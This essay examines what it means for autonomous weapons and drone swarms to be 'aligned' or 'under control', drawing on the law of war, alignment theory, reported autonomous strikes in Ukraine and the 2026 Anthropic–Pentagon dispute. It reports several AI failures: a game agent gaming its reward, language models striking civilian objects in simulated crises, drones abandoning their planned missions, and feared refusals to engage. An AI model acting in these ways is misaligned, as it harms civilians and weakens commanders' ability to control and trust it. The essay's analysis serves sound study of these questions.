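# When autonomous weapons and swarms count as "aligned" or "under control", and why observers disagree

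## Autonomous weapons, the people who judge them, and three ways their judgements differ

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have had such weapons since the 1980s, many of them guns that defend ships against missiles. Small computers and image-recognition software have since made it possible to build cheap autonomous drones and to send drones out in swarms. A swarm is several uncrewed vehicles that coordinate with one another and that a person directs as a group.

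People who argue about these weapons often ask whether a weapon is aligned or under control. "Aligned" is a term from AI safety research, and means that what a system does or pursues agrees with some party's instructions, intentions, interests or values. "Under control" means that some party can bring about, limit or stop what the system does. Most of the disagreement arises because neither definition specifies the party. A drone that destroys an enemy radar on its commander's orders agrees with the commander's intentions, but not with the interests of the soldiers inside the radar truck. How much of the resulting disagreement is real, how much comes from missing information, and how much disappears once everyone accepts a common standard such as the law of war?

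### From the homing missile to the drone group

The definition depends on what a weapon does, not on how it looks or what technology it uses. An autonomous weapon need not contain AI, as A News noted in its report on the Geneva arms talks of November 2026, and a military drone under full remote control does not qualify. The typical autonomous weapon compares sensor readings (heat, shape, movement, speed) with a stored target profile, as Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) describes, and attacks when the two match. The person who switched it on may therefore not know which object it will hit, or when and where.

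The radar-homing missile is near the bottom of the scale. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the American rules on autonomy in weapons, described it to Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A pilot believes that an enemy radar is a legitimate target and fires. After some distance, the missile turns on its seeker, finds a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises the missile after launch, and the radar may be on a hospital roof. Horowitz calls this weapon semi-autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* quotes the Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only individual targets or specific target groups "that have been selected by an operator".

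The Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun on warships. When too many missiles approach at once, an operator switches on an algorithm, and the gun picks targets and shoots at them by itself. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. It searches for radar emissions and dives at their source, which Just Security observes arguably makes it autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Mechanically it has much in common with the homing missile. The difference is that the missile's pilot had a particular radar in mind, while the Harpy's crew had only a kind of target and an area to search.

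Newer loitering munitions replace the radar seeker with a camera and a classifier that checks images for a target such as a Russian tank. The most autonomous systems are groups of drones that find targets and coordinate their attacks without an operator. The closest example in combat is the Russian V2U. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it as flying in formations of six or seven.

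A weapon's place on the scale also depends on what its owners let it do. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out an entire attack on its own, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision, so in practice it is a semi-autonomous weapon. This can lead to disputes, as with the Turkish Kargu-2. After a 2021 UN report on its use in Libya, some analysts concluded that it had hunted retreating fighters on its own, but the manufacturer, STM, denies that the drone was fully autonomous.

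An autonomous weapon can still be under human control. In *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) compared twelve official definitions and found that some, including the French one, equate autonomy with the absence of control. They argue that people can deploy a machine that operates without human intervention and still keep a meaningful form of control over it, since automation makes intervention unnecessary but not impossible.

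### The law and the observers

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of war, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. The rule of distinction allows attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, which they must distinguish from civilians and civilian objects. The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to spare civilians, such as verifying a target or calling off a strike. Attackers also may not target anyone who is hors de combat ("out of the fight") through surrender, wounds or capture, unless that person keeps fighting or tries to escape.

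An observer, in what follows, is anyone who judges whether a weapon is aligned or under control. Their positions differ a good deal.

| Observer | What they want | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, who handles the system during its use | A machine that behaves as it did in training | The control screen, while the link holds |
| Commander, who decides on its use and sets its limits | Military effect within orders and the law | Intelligence before launch, reports afterwards |
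| Developer | A product that meets its specification | Code, training data, test results; seldom the battlefield |
| State | Success in the war, legal standing, no unwanted escalation | What its own forces report |
| Target | To survive, if need be by surrendering | The drone overhead, nothing of its software |
| Civilian | To stay unharmed | The drones, but neither their orders nor their target profile |
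| Adversary | To know whether someone ordered the strike, and what comes next | Wreckage, flight paths, radio traffic |
| Inspector | To check that a weapon obeys a rule | What the owner discloses |
| Court | To establish who did what, and with what knowledge | Records and witnesses, often years later |

### Twenty drones over ten square kilometres

The following invented example tests the definitions. A commander releases 20 drones for 30 minutes over an area of 10 square kilometres to attack air-defence radars. The drones exchange data and divide the targets among themselves using a programmed rule. After five minutes the radio link to the operator fails, and for the remaining 25 nobody can watch the drones or call them back. One radar is beside a clinic. The crew of another sees the drones coming and tries to surrender.

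The observers will disagree about what happened even if the software works exactly as its developer intended.

### Aims, information, description

Suppose that a drone destroys a third radar, far from any civilian, while the radar's crew are at their posts. The commander calls the weapon aligned, and a survivor from the crew calls it hostile. Both saw the same explosion and are judging the same drone, but they measure it against different goals, so their verdicts show dependence on aims. This dependence is real but easy to explain, because "aligned" is short for "aligned with someone". Once the two say with whom, they can agree that the drone carried out the commander's order and acted against the crew's interest in staying alive.

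Dependence on information arises when observers can see or predict different things about the weapon. If a drone breaks off its dive at the radar beside the clinic, the operator, whose screen has been blank since the fifth minute, cannot tell whether the software recognised the clinic or lost the radar. A developer with the drone's log might know at once. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* describes a real example of this problem. A drone whose pilot has designated the target can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that chooses for itself. The two differ in their software and in whether a person made the final decision, and nobody can see either difference from a distance. More evidence would settle such a dispute, although in war it may be destroyed with the drone.

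Dependence on description occurs when observers share a goal and agree on the facts but divide the events differently. If 19 drones hit radars and one hits the clinic, an officer who assesses the swarm reports a successful mission with one error, while an officer who assesses only the drone that hit the clinic reports an attack on a protected building. In a subtler case from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to seek cover by the time the swarm arrives. If the target is still "that formation", a human selected it and the swarm counts as semi-autonomous. If each tank is now a separate target, the swarm is selecting its own targets. The flight path and software are the same in both readings. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* draws a wider boundary around the weapon, arguing that the software which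 fuses sensor data, assigns targets and directs the drones is itself a weapon system.

Actual disputes usually involve all three differences. One way to separate them is to give the disputants the same goal to measure against, then the same evidence, then the same boundary around the system, and note at which step they stop disagreeing.

If observers never stop disagreeing, a much stronger claim becomes relevant, that there is no fact of the matter. This doesn't follow just because judgements depend on the observer. Whether the clinic is to the left of the radar depends on where one stands, but the answer is true or false for anyone who specifies a standpoint. The British defence ministry came close to the stronger claim in 2018, when it wrote that the assessment of autonomy is "subjective and contextual". Taddeo and Blanchard reject this. On their account, an artificial agent is autonomous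 if it can change its own internal states (for a neural network, its configuration at a given moment) without the direct intervention of another agent. Both rule-based and learning systems can meet this definition, but a landmine does not, because it only reacts to a trigger.

Their criterion gives "autonomous" a definite meaning, but it doesn't settle harder words such as "aligned", because a machine can pass the test and be aligned with nobody, or with the wrong people. The stronger claim is most plausible for proportionality. The law doesn't specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify, so two honest lawyers with the same order, video and boundary could still disagree about attacking the radar beside the clinic. But if a drone attacks the clinic when no radar is nearby and nobody is using the building for military purposes, they don't need to weigh civilian harm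 against military advantage to judge the attack.

### How far autonomy in combat has come

In Ukraine, both sides routinely use what soldiers call last-mile autonomy, in which a person picks the target and software completes the attack even if jamming cuts the radio link. Dozens of Ukrainian units have a drone whose onboard computer takes over for the final 500 metres, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry said that successful AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold since the start of the year, Hindustan Times reported. These drones are not autonomous weapons in the sense used here, because a person picks the target.

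The evidence for weapons that select their own targets is thinner, though no longer negligible. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and killed three civilians. Its operators had chosen the station. Ukrainian officers and drone experts told Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, that the drone then chose the exact object to strike, most likely propane tanks. Drones recovered in the city had no antennas, which is evidence against remote piloting. The evidence that the weapon could recognise and select a target comes from unencrypted code on an Nvidia minicomputer, as described by Ukrainian officials. Nvidia confirmed only that the minicomputer in the photographs was its product.

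The V2U, which has a longer record, first appeared in combat in February 2025, according to Ukrainian intelligence cited in Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). CSIS judges that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system, and points to V2Us from October and November 2025 that had no modem or other means of outside communication. CSIS also reports that in May 2025 seven V2Us left their planned mission after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. But V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 still carried modems, so the lack of modems in the later drones doesn't prove that the May attack happened without an operator. CSIS says it is inferring that the drones coordinate by recognising markings painted on each other's wings.

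Ukraine may have been the first country to use drones that killed without a human making the decision. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, says that around mid-2024 ten drones cut their link to their operators near Chasiv Yar, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers on their own. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed this. The people who launched the drones did not see the attack. Niles, in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, recounts that they sent piloted drones afterwards and found two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

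By contrast, *Defining Autonomy*, from mid-2026, states that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy". Kateryna Bondar co-wrote this paper and also wrote the study of Russia's drones, so the difference comes from a stricter standard rather than a dispute between rival experts. In this paper, end-to-end autonomy means that a drone receives a goal and works out everything else, from its route to its method of attack. A drone that someone sends to a particular petrol station doesn't meet that standard, but it still meets the definition of an autonomous weapon once it picks the tank. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) reported in April that full autonomy did not exist on the Ukrainian battlefield, but it relied on an older CSIS study of Ukraine's own forces.

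Swarms are less developed. The head of Ukraine's defence AI centre told AFP in May 2026 that they were being tested. Swarmer, a Ukrainian-American company, says it has used early swarm technology in combat since April 2024, with humans choosing the targets. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose firm makes autonomy modules for drones, called swarms "totally overhyped". Chinese state television broadcast a demonstration in January with one soldier in charge of more than 200 drones. A swarm of twenty drones that divided up targets among themselves without a link to any person would go somewhat beyond the ten drones in Kokhanovskyy's unconfirmed account.

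## Aligned with whom: the operator, the law, the civilian and the target

AI researchers often write about alignment without saying whose goals they mean. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment and finds that most never define values, and that researchers hardly ask whose values they have in mind. For a chatbot this omission often matters little, because the company, the user and the public want much the same thing from, say, a recipe. But weapons exist to do something to people who don't want it, so calling one aligned says very little unless the speaker specifies with whom, by what standard and how closely.

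### Six things a weapon could be aligned with

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives the usual list of what an AI system could follow: a person's instructions, their expressed intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed, their interests, or values, by which Gabriel means what the system morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. In a weapon, these soon require different behaviour.

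A drone's instructions are its target profile. Suppose the 20 drones in the earlier example look for antennas that emit on certain frequencies, and a village weather radar emits on the same ones. A drone that destroys the weather radar has followed its instructions but has not done what the commander intended, which was to blind the enemy's air defences. Gabriel gives the example of an agent that researchers trained to score points in a racing game, which went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

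Following intentions would be better, but a commander's intentions are hard to put into software and can change faster than anyone can update it. Benjamin Zeskind, a military lawyer, points out in the Lieber Institute's *Brian Christian's The Alignment Problem* (2025) that commanders convey their intent in phone calls, emails, meetings and formal orders, and may revise it daily. If the radio link fails in the fifth minute and the commander agrees to a ceasefire in the tenth, the drones will keep acting on the intention they were given at launch. A commander may also intend something terrible, which Gabriel gives as a reason to limit the role of intentions, however well a machine can follow them.

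Developers could instead train the software on records of past strikes, so that it learns what commanders actually choose. It would also learn their bad habits, and it would learn very little about surrender because few of the recordings will show it. Asking what a rational and informed commander would want corrects for the commander's ignorance. If the commander would have called off the attack on learning about the clinic, the drone should break off. But a malicious commander can know all the facts, reason well and still want the radar crew dead after they surrender.

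Interests are what is objectively good for someone, and the radar crew clearly has an interest in staying alive. But the commander's pilots do too, and a working radar may get them killed. Gabriel concludes that appealing to interests requires a further principle for trading off one person's claims against another's. Values could supply that principle, but someone has to choose them, and two societies at war seldom choose them together.

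### LaCroix's three axes

Most of this work assumes one person giving orders to one machine. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) describes the same assumption in the wider field. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats the variety of people as part of the alignment problem.

His model comes from economics, where a principal delegates a task and an agent carries it out. Shareholders, for instance, delegate the running of a company to a manager, who may prefer spending money on a large office to paying it out as dividends. Between humans, such conflicting aims are neither sufficient nor necessary for a principal-agent problem. If the shareholders had the same information as the manager, they could in theory write a contract that made it in the manager's interest to serve them. Even a manager who shares their aims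 completely can fail them if one side knows something that the other doesn't.

Unlike human agents, machines have no aims until people program some in. People can't specify a complicated aim completely, so a badly specified aim can cause misalignment by itself. On LaCroix's definition, a value alignment problem can arise whenever a human principal delegates a task to an AI agent and either the agent's objective differs from the principal's true objective or the agent and principal have different information. He then describes three axes along which a system can be misaligned.

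The objectives axis concerns how well the system's formal objective, which is always a proxy, captures the real goal. LaCroix's main example is software that predicts where crime will happen from records of past arrests. Arrests reflect where the police have been, so the software sends officers back to the same districts. They make more arrests there, and those arrests go into the next round of training. The drones use radar emissions as a proxy for air defence, and this proxy fails for the weather radar.

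LaCroix borrows three problems from economics for the information axis. Moral hazard means the principal can't observe what the agent does, as with the commander after the fifth minute. Adverse selection means the principal didn't know the agent's abilities before delegating, as when an army buys image-recognition software without learning how it performs in fog. Non-verifiability means an outsider such as a court can't confirm what happened.

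The principals axis concerns whose goals count. LaCroix distinguishes shareholders, who build, deploy, use or regulate a system, from stakeholders, whom it affects. A system can serve one group well and the other badly, and he expects the most serious misalignment where the two groups don't overlap. With the drones, the groups hardly overlap. The commander and the developer are shareholders, while the villagers and the radar crew are stakeholders with no say in the design.

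Progress along one axis does not guarantee progress along the others, and it can make them worse. A more complex model may capture the goal better but be harder to inspect. Including more people's goals makes the objective harder to write down. LaCroix concludes that full alignment with everyone is incoherent for any sufficiently complex system, and that the sensible question is whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". Answering that question falls to institutions, which decide who sets the objectives, who may inspect the system and who can challenge its use.

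He also predicts that alignment gets harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people. His example of an easy case is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which has a narrow task and few people with a direct stake in it. Weapons complicate this prediction. A radar-hunting drone also has a narrow task, which helps its engineers specify an objective, but the interests of the commander and the radar crew still conflict.

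LaCroix's principals axis matches what the opening section called dependence on aims, and his information axis matches dependence on information. None of his three axes covers dependence on description, meaning whether we judge one drone or all twenty.

The model's weak point for weapons is its use of the word "principal". In economics, a principal delegates something to an agent. The radar crew delegated nothing to the drone, so it didn't betray them, just as a manager who beats a rival firm hasn't betrayed that firm's shareholders. LaCroix's definition allows affected people to count as principals, which gives the crew's objection a place in the model but doesn't show that the objection is sound.

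### A definition for commanders

An officer deciding whether to field a drone needs a narrower definition of alignment. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, propose a checklist for military AI with alignment as its first item. Browne serves in the US Air Force and Bailey works at the National Intelligence University. They define alignment as the degree to which a system's objectives, behaviour and outputs are consistent with the goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement that human commanders set. Rules of engagement are a military's own orders about when its members may use force. A loitering munition, for example, must respect no-strike zones and ceasefires, and must not "creatively" look for targets outside its authorisation.

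This definition settles LaCroix's third axis by fiat, making the commander the principal. The interests of villagers and enemy soldiers count only through the constraints that commanders choose to impose. The definition still requires more than obedience. Browne and Bailey refer to lawful orders and to avoiding civilian harm, and they want testers to put the system through scenarios designed to provoke forbidden actions, where a drone fails if it takes one.

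They admit that "aligned enough" is partly a value judgement, and suggest thresholds, such as no violations of certain constraints in extensive testing. LaCroix thinks nobody can measure alignment with a complex goal, even in principle, because anyone who could measure the gap between the proxy and the goal could use that measurement to build a better proxy. Both may be right about different constraints, since testers can count how often a drone enters a no-strike zone but have no similar count for whether it "avoids excessive harm".

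*Acceptable Misalignment* (Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that some misalignment will always remain in robots that keep learning after they leave the factory. It calls this misalignment acceptable if the remaining risk of harm is limited, justified and open to reassessment. The paper compares such robots to a playground, where a child may still fall, but not far and not onto concrete. The comparison doesn't carry over well to weapons, because parents accept the playground's risks for their own children, whereas the villagers near the radars bear a risk that somebody else accepted for them.

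### One dive, four verdicts

Suppose the commander wants every air-defence radar out of action before aircraft arrive that evening. The table lists six things a drone might do and, for each, whether it fits the commander's intent, whether it complies with IHL, whether the villagers come to harm during the 30 minutes, and whether the radar crew survive.

| What the drone does | Commander's intent | IHL | Villagers' safety | Radar crew's survival |
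|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys an isolated radar with its crew at their posts | Served | Lawful | Unharmed | Killed |
| Destroys the radar beside the clinic and injures patients | Served | Open: depends on expected harm and anticipated advantage | Harmed | Killed |
| Breaks off its dive at the radar beside the clinic | Not served | Lawful | Unharmed | Alive |
| Destroys the weather radar, which has no military use | Not served | Not a lawful target | Harmed | Alive |
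| Dives at a crew who have left their radar with raised hands | Not served | Not a lawful target | Unharmed | Killed |
| Waits until the surrendering crew are clear, then destroys the radar | Served | Lawful | Unharmed | Alive |

In the second row, the same dive is a success for the operator, a legal dispute, a disaster for the clinic and fatal for the target. More footage might narrow the legal dispute, but the four assessments would still differ because they are answers to different questions.

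The last row is the only one in which everyone gets what they want. The commander wanted the radar gone and had no particular need for the crew to die, so the conflict between commander and crew is smaller than it first appears. The behaviour in this row is also the hardest to build, because the drone has to recognise a surrender and use battery power while it waits.

The entries in two of the columns could change with the circumstances. If the commander had ordered that nobody should survive, killing the surrendering crew would serve the commander's intent, but the entry under IHL would stay the same, which is a good reason to keep the law separate from the commander's wishes. The villagers' column depends on how long a period it covers. If the radars were protecting the village from bombers, "unharmed" in the first row may be true only until the evening.

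### Does only the operator count?

A common reply is that alignment only ever meant doing what the operator wants, so the radar crew's view is irrelevant. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, gives the best-known version of this definition: an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. An assistant that buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges, is aligned but mistaken. Because this definition concerns motives, better knowledge would make the assistant more useful but not more aligned. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, use the term direct alignment for a system that pursues its operator's goals, regardless of how this affects others. They contrast it with social alignment, which takes into account the welfare of everyone the system affects.

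The narrow definition has two advantages. It separates getting a machine to do what someone wants from deciding what anyone should want, so engineers can find a fault without first settling the ethics of the war. It also resembles how armies already work. They don't judge a soldier's performance by what the enemy wants. Kyle Bogosian, who served in a field artillery unit and defends autonomous weapons, describes rules of engagement as an algorithm that soldiers memorise, and says soldiers don't weigh the morality of each kill.

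But a definition can't show that the crew's view is irrelevant. Christiano chose his definition because he thinks the problem it picks out is more urgent, and he grants that a broader definition would be defensible. If "aligned" means "aligned with the operator", the crew can make the same objection without using the word. The definition also fits present drones badly. Christiano concedes that it is unclear how to apply a word like "motive" to an AI system, and that the question of alignment may not be meaningful for very limited systems. For a device that homes in on radar emissions, people can only compare its behaviour with what somebody wanted.

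The comparison with soldiers also counts against the argument. In Bogosian's own account, soldiers follow orders as long as the orders are lawful. A soldier who shoots prisoners on command has done what his superior wanted, but he has also committed a war crime. Armies already expect soldiers to answer to someone besides the person giving the orders, and this protects the enemy, among others. The argument is acceptable as a rule for using the word "aligned", but it gives no reason to leave the target out.

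### Can a weapon be aligned with human values?

The opposite argument is that a weapon which serves one side can't be aligned with human values, because the people it kills are human too. Salvaggio (2026) comes close to this in *America's First War in Age of LLMs Exposes Myth of AI Alignment*. Writing in the first days of the American war in Iran, when the Pentagon was in open dispute with the AI company Anthropic over military uses of its models, he argued that such events expose the limits of "alignment to human values". LaCroix gives a more logical version of the argument. If "human values" are the values that all people share, every additional person shrinks the set, until only words like "justice" and "welfare" remain, which are too vague to program.

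Read strictly, the argument is too broad, because it would also apply to courts and tax offices, which act against the wishes of some of the people they deal with. Korinek and Balwit discuss two corporations whose AI systems compete for the same customers. Each system harms the rival firm, yet it can be aligned with society as a whole, because society permits lawful competition that benefits consumers. One could say the same of a lawful strike. The law that permits the commander's strike also permits the radar crew to help shoot down the commander's pilots.

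The analogy with business competition is limited. The employees of a bankrupt firm live to find other work, and society allows competition because it expects to benefit. The law of war restricts killing without approving of it or assuming that society gains from war. A drone that lawfully destroys a radar has therefore followed rules that both sides accept, which is much less than being aligned with human values. No army or developer should use that phrase to describe a weapon, as the argument holds, but it would be wrong to conclude that enemies can share no standard at all.

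### Does a lawful target have a complaint?

The crew at their posts have an interest in surviving, but philosophers disagree about whether the attacker wrongs them by killing them. Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* that soldiers are moral equals. *Killing in war and the moral equality thesis* (2016) summarises his view as holding that combatants have an equal right to kill one another, whether or not their cause is just. On this view, political leaders are responsible for starting an unjust war, and soldiers are responsible only for how they fight it. The crew's death is then a misfortune for them, but it gives them no complaint against the commander.

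Jeff McMahan rejects this. He judges soldiers as individuals, by the principles that govern self-defence outside war. A guard who draws a gun on a bank robber doesn't give the robber a right to shoot him. If the commander's country is the aggressor, the radar crew are in the guard's position. They have done nothing to lose their right to life, and a strike that kills them wrongs them even if it is lawful. Barry and Christie, in *The Moral Equality of Combatants*, defend a position in between, on which combatants on opposite sides have equal moral status only sometimes.

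If Walzer is right, a drone that keeps to the rules of combat violates none of the rights that enemy soldiers hold against their attacker. If McMahan is right, no sensor could detect whether the target has a valid complaint, because that depends on why the two countries are fighting. The same drone would then wrong the crew in one war and not in another. Followers of Walzer and McMahan could agree to judge the strike by whether it respects the crew's rights, watch the same video and draw the same boundary around the system, and they would still disagree because their dispute is about ethics.

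Skerker, Purves and Jenkins argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other human combatants, under a kind of martial contract, and that a commander can't pass this permission on to a machine. If so, an autonomous strike would wrong the targeted crew where a piloted one would not, whichever side's cause is just. It is hard to say where to draw the line, though. A pilot who fires a radar-homing missile has no more control over its last few seconds than the crew that launches a Harpy, and it isn't obvious why the contract should cover the missile and not the Harpy.

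### How much the law settles

IHL is the best candidate for a common standard because it binds the commander and the radar crew alike, whichever side is in the right. Even McMahan thinks the law should treat soldiers on both sides equally, since each side will believe its own cause is just. IHL also resembles the fair principles Gabriel was looking for, which people with different moral beliefs could endorse. Some lawyers already describe alignment in these terms. Hartridge and Walker-Munro (2025) write in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the AI Alignment Problem* that the challenge is to ensure that a weapon "only kills the right people and destroys the right objects".

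People who disagree about a great deal may all rank option A above B and C without agreeing on how B compares with C. Korinek and Balwit call a system socially aligned if its choices never contradict this kind of shared partial ordering. International humanitarian law provides one. It ranks sparing a clinic above attacking it when nobody is using it for military purposes, and sparing a surrendered crew above killing them. Two enemies who accept the law and know the same facts must reach the same verdict on such cases.

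Engineers can build some of these rankings into a weapon. Galliott, in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, calls for AI that averts attacks on protected symbols, protected sites and people signalling surrender. Researchers can also test whether a model follows them. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which language models chose targets for nations in conflict. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, which have all since been overtaken. All three attacked civilian objects, with LLaMA averaging 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The figures show that compliance with distinction can be measured, but they don't indicate how a drone would behave, because these were off-the-shelf chatbot models in a war game.

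Drinkall measured how much civilian harm the models tolerated and found that an average casualty score rose from 16.5 early in a crisis to 27.7 late in it, but the law on proportionality sets no score at which harm becomes excessive. Zeskind adds that two strikes with identical facts on the ground can differ in lawfulness because of something nobody can observe on the battlefield. Destroying the radar beside the clinic may be worth more on the eve of an offensive than a week later, and a drone's sensors can't detect when an offensive is planned. He also asks whose judgement programmers would be encoding, even if they could express all this in numbers.

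The law is also vague about how often a weapon may fail. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker uses a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that a significantly unreliable or unpredictable weapon conflicts with this rule, but the rule doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) replies to critics who doubt that autonomous weapons can reliably distinguish lawful targets. It argues that they misunderstand the principle of distinction, which places a duty on combatants. Combatants can sometimes meet that duty with a crude weapon by choosing carefully where to send it. Using drones that can't recognise a clinic might be lawful over an empty desert but unlawful over a village. An inspector who examines only the software and a lawyer who examines the whole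 operation could therefore reach opposite verdicts, and each could be right about what they examined.

A strike can be lawful and still plainly wrong. In *Army of None*, Scharre recalls a patrol in Afghanistan on which a young girl scouted his team's position for the enemy. The law of war sets no minimum age for combatants, so she became a lawful target by taking part in the hostilities. Nobody on the team proposed shooting her, but a weapon aligned only with the law would have been permitted to do so.

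The villagers have their own reason to want more protection than the law gives them, because a proportionate attack may still kill some of them. Armies can narrow this gap with rules of engagement that are stricter than the law. The state that fields the weapon, the commander who sets its limits and the developer who writes its software all help decide how much stricter the rules should be, and they may disagree.

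## When the state, the commander and the developer disagree

A commander often relies on software that a private company trained and a government department bought, and each may have its own idea of what the software is for. Defining alignment only as doing what the operator wants assumes that the operator's side wants one thing. In 2026 a dispute of this kind between a developer and a buyer went to court. The developer was Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, and the buyer was the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

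### Two uses that Anthropic ruled out

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the military could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the defence department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

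Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, even where it is legal. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements without a warrant, and a capable model could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. His main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that the most advanced models are "simply not reliable enough" to run them, though he added that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to help make the models more reliable, but that the department had not accepted.

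The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons but wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The two sides were therefore arguing more about who could rule out a weapon than about any particular weapon.

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger, while the second implied it was essential. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation, accusing the company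 of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He made the designation formal on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, who had negotiated for the department, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

### What "imperfect alignment" could mean

Hegseth had already made the same demand of every AI supplier. His January memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" into their AI contracts and wanted the latest models in service within 30 days of their public release. He also created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, which would include those in the department's own policy directive on autonomy in weapons.

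Hegseth wrote under the heading "Speed Wins" that the department must accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment, and he may have meant it in the ordinary sense of agreement between departments and policies. He used the word that way elsewhere in the memorandum, and his next sentence ordered officials to measure how fast they deploy AI. On this reading, he was telling offices not to wait for one another, which has little to do with how a weapon behaves.

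He may also have meant it as AI researchers do, which fits a passage about deploying AI models. In that case, the models should presumably be aligned with the commanders who use them, and he was accepting that models will sometimes depart from their commanders' wishes. This may be reasonable for some uses and reckless for others. A model that misunderstands a request for a supply report may waste staff time, but one that misunderstands a target list can kill people. The memorandum covers both kinds of use, since its projects run from chatbots for three million staff to AI agents for "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. In their checklist for military AI, Browne and Bailey wanted thresholds for how much misalignment to tolerate, but Hegseth set none.

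He is less likely to have meant alignment with values that developers train into their models. He objected to "ideological 'tuning'" as a fault to remove, so he would hardly have described its absence as a risk.

If Hegseth was using the term in the researchers' sense, the department accepted in January that models might not do what commanders want, then banned a supplier in March partly because it feared the same of that supplier's model. Someone could defend both decisions on the grounds that testers can estimate how often a model makes mistakes, but a supplier that disapproves of an operation could change the model's behaviour at a critical moment. That defence depends on whether Anthropic could make such a change.

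### Two courts look at the same model

Michael had written on 2 March that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the record to support this. Anthropic delivers a finished model and can't see the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. Its ban on autonomous warfare was "a purely contractual limit" that it could not enforce technically, and the government had stopped arguing that the company had backdoor access. On 27 August Lin ruled that the department had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the designation also failed under the statute, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary".

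The department had issued a second designation under another statute, which covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic, whatever its motives, manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. The judges accepted that the department could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" running on Claude might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was worried about threats such as foreign sabotage, not about an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

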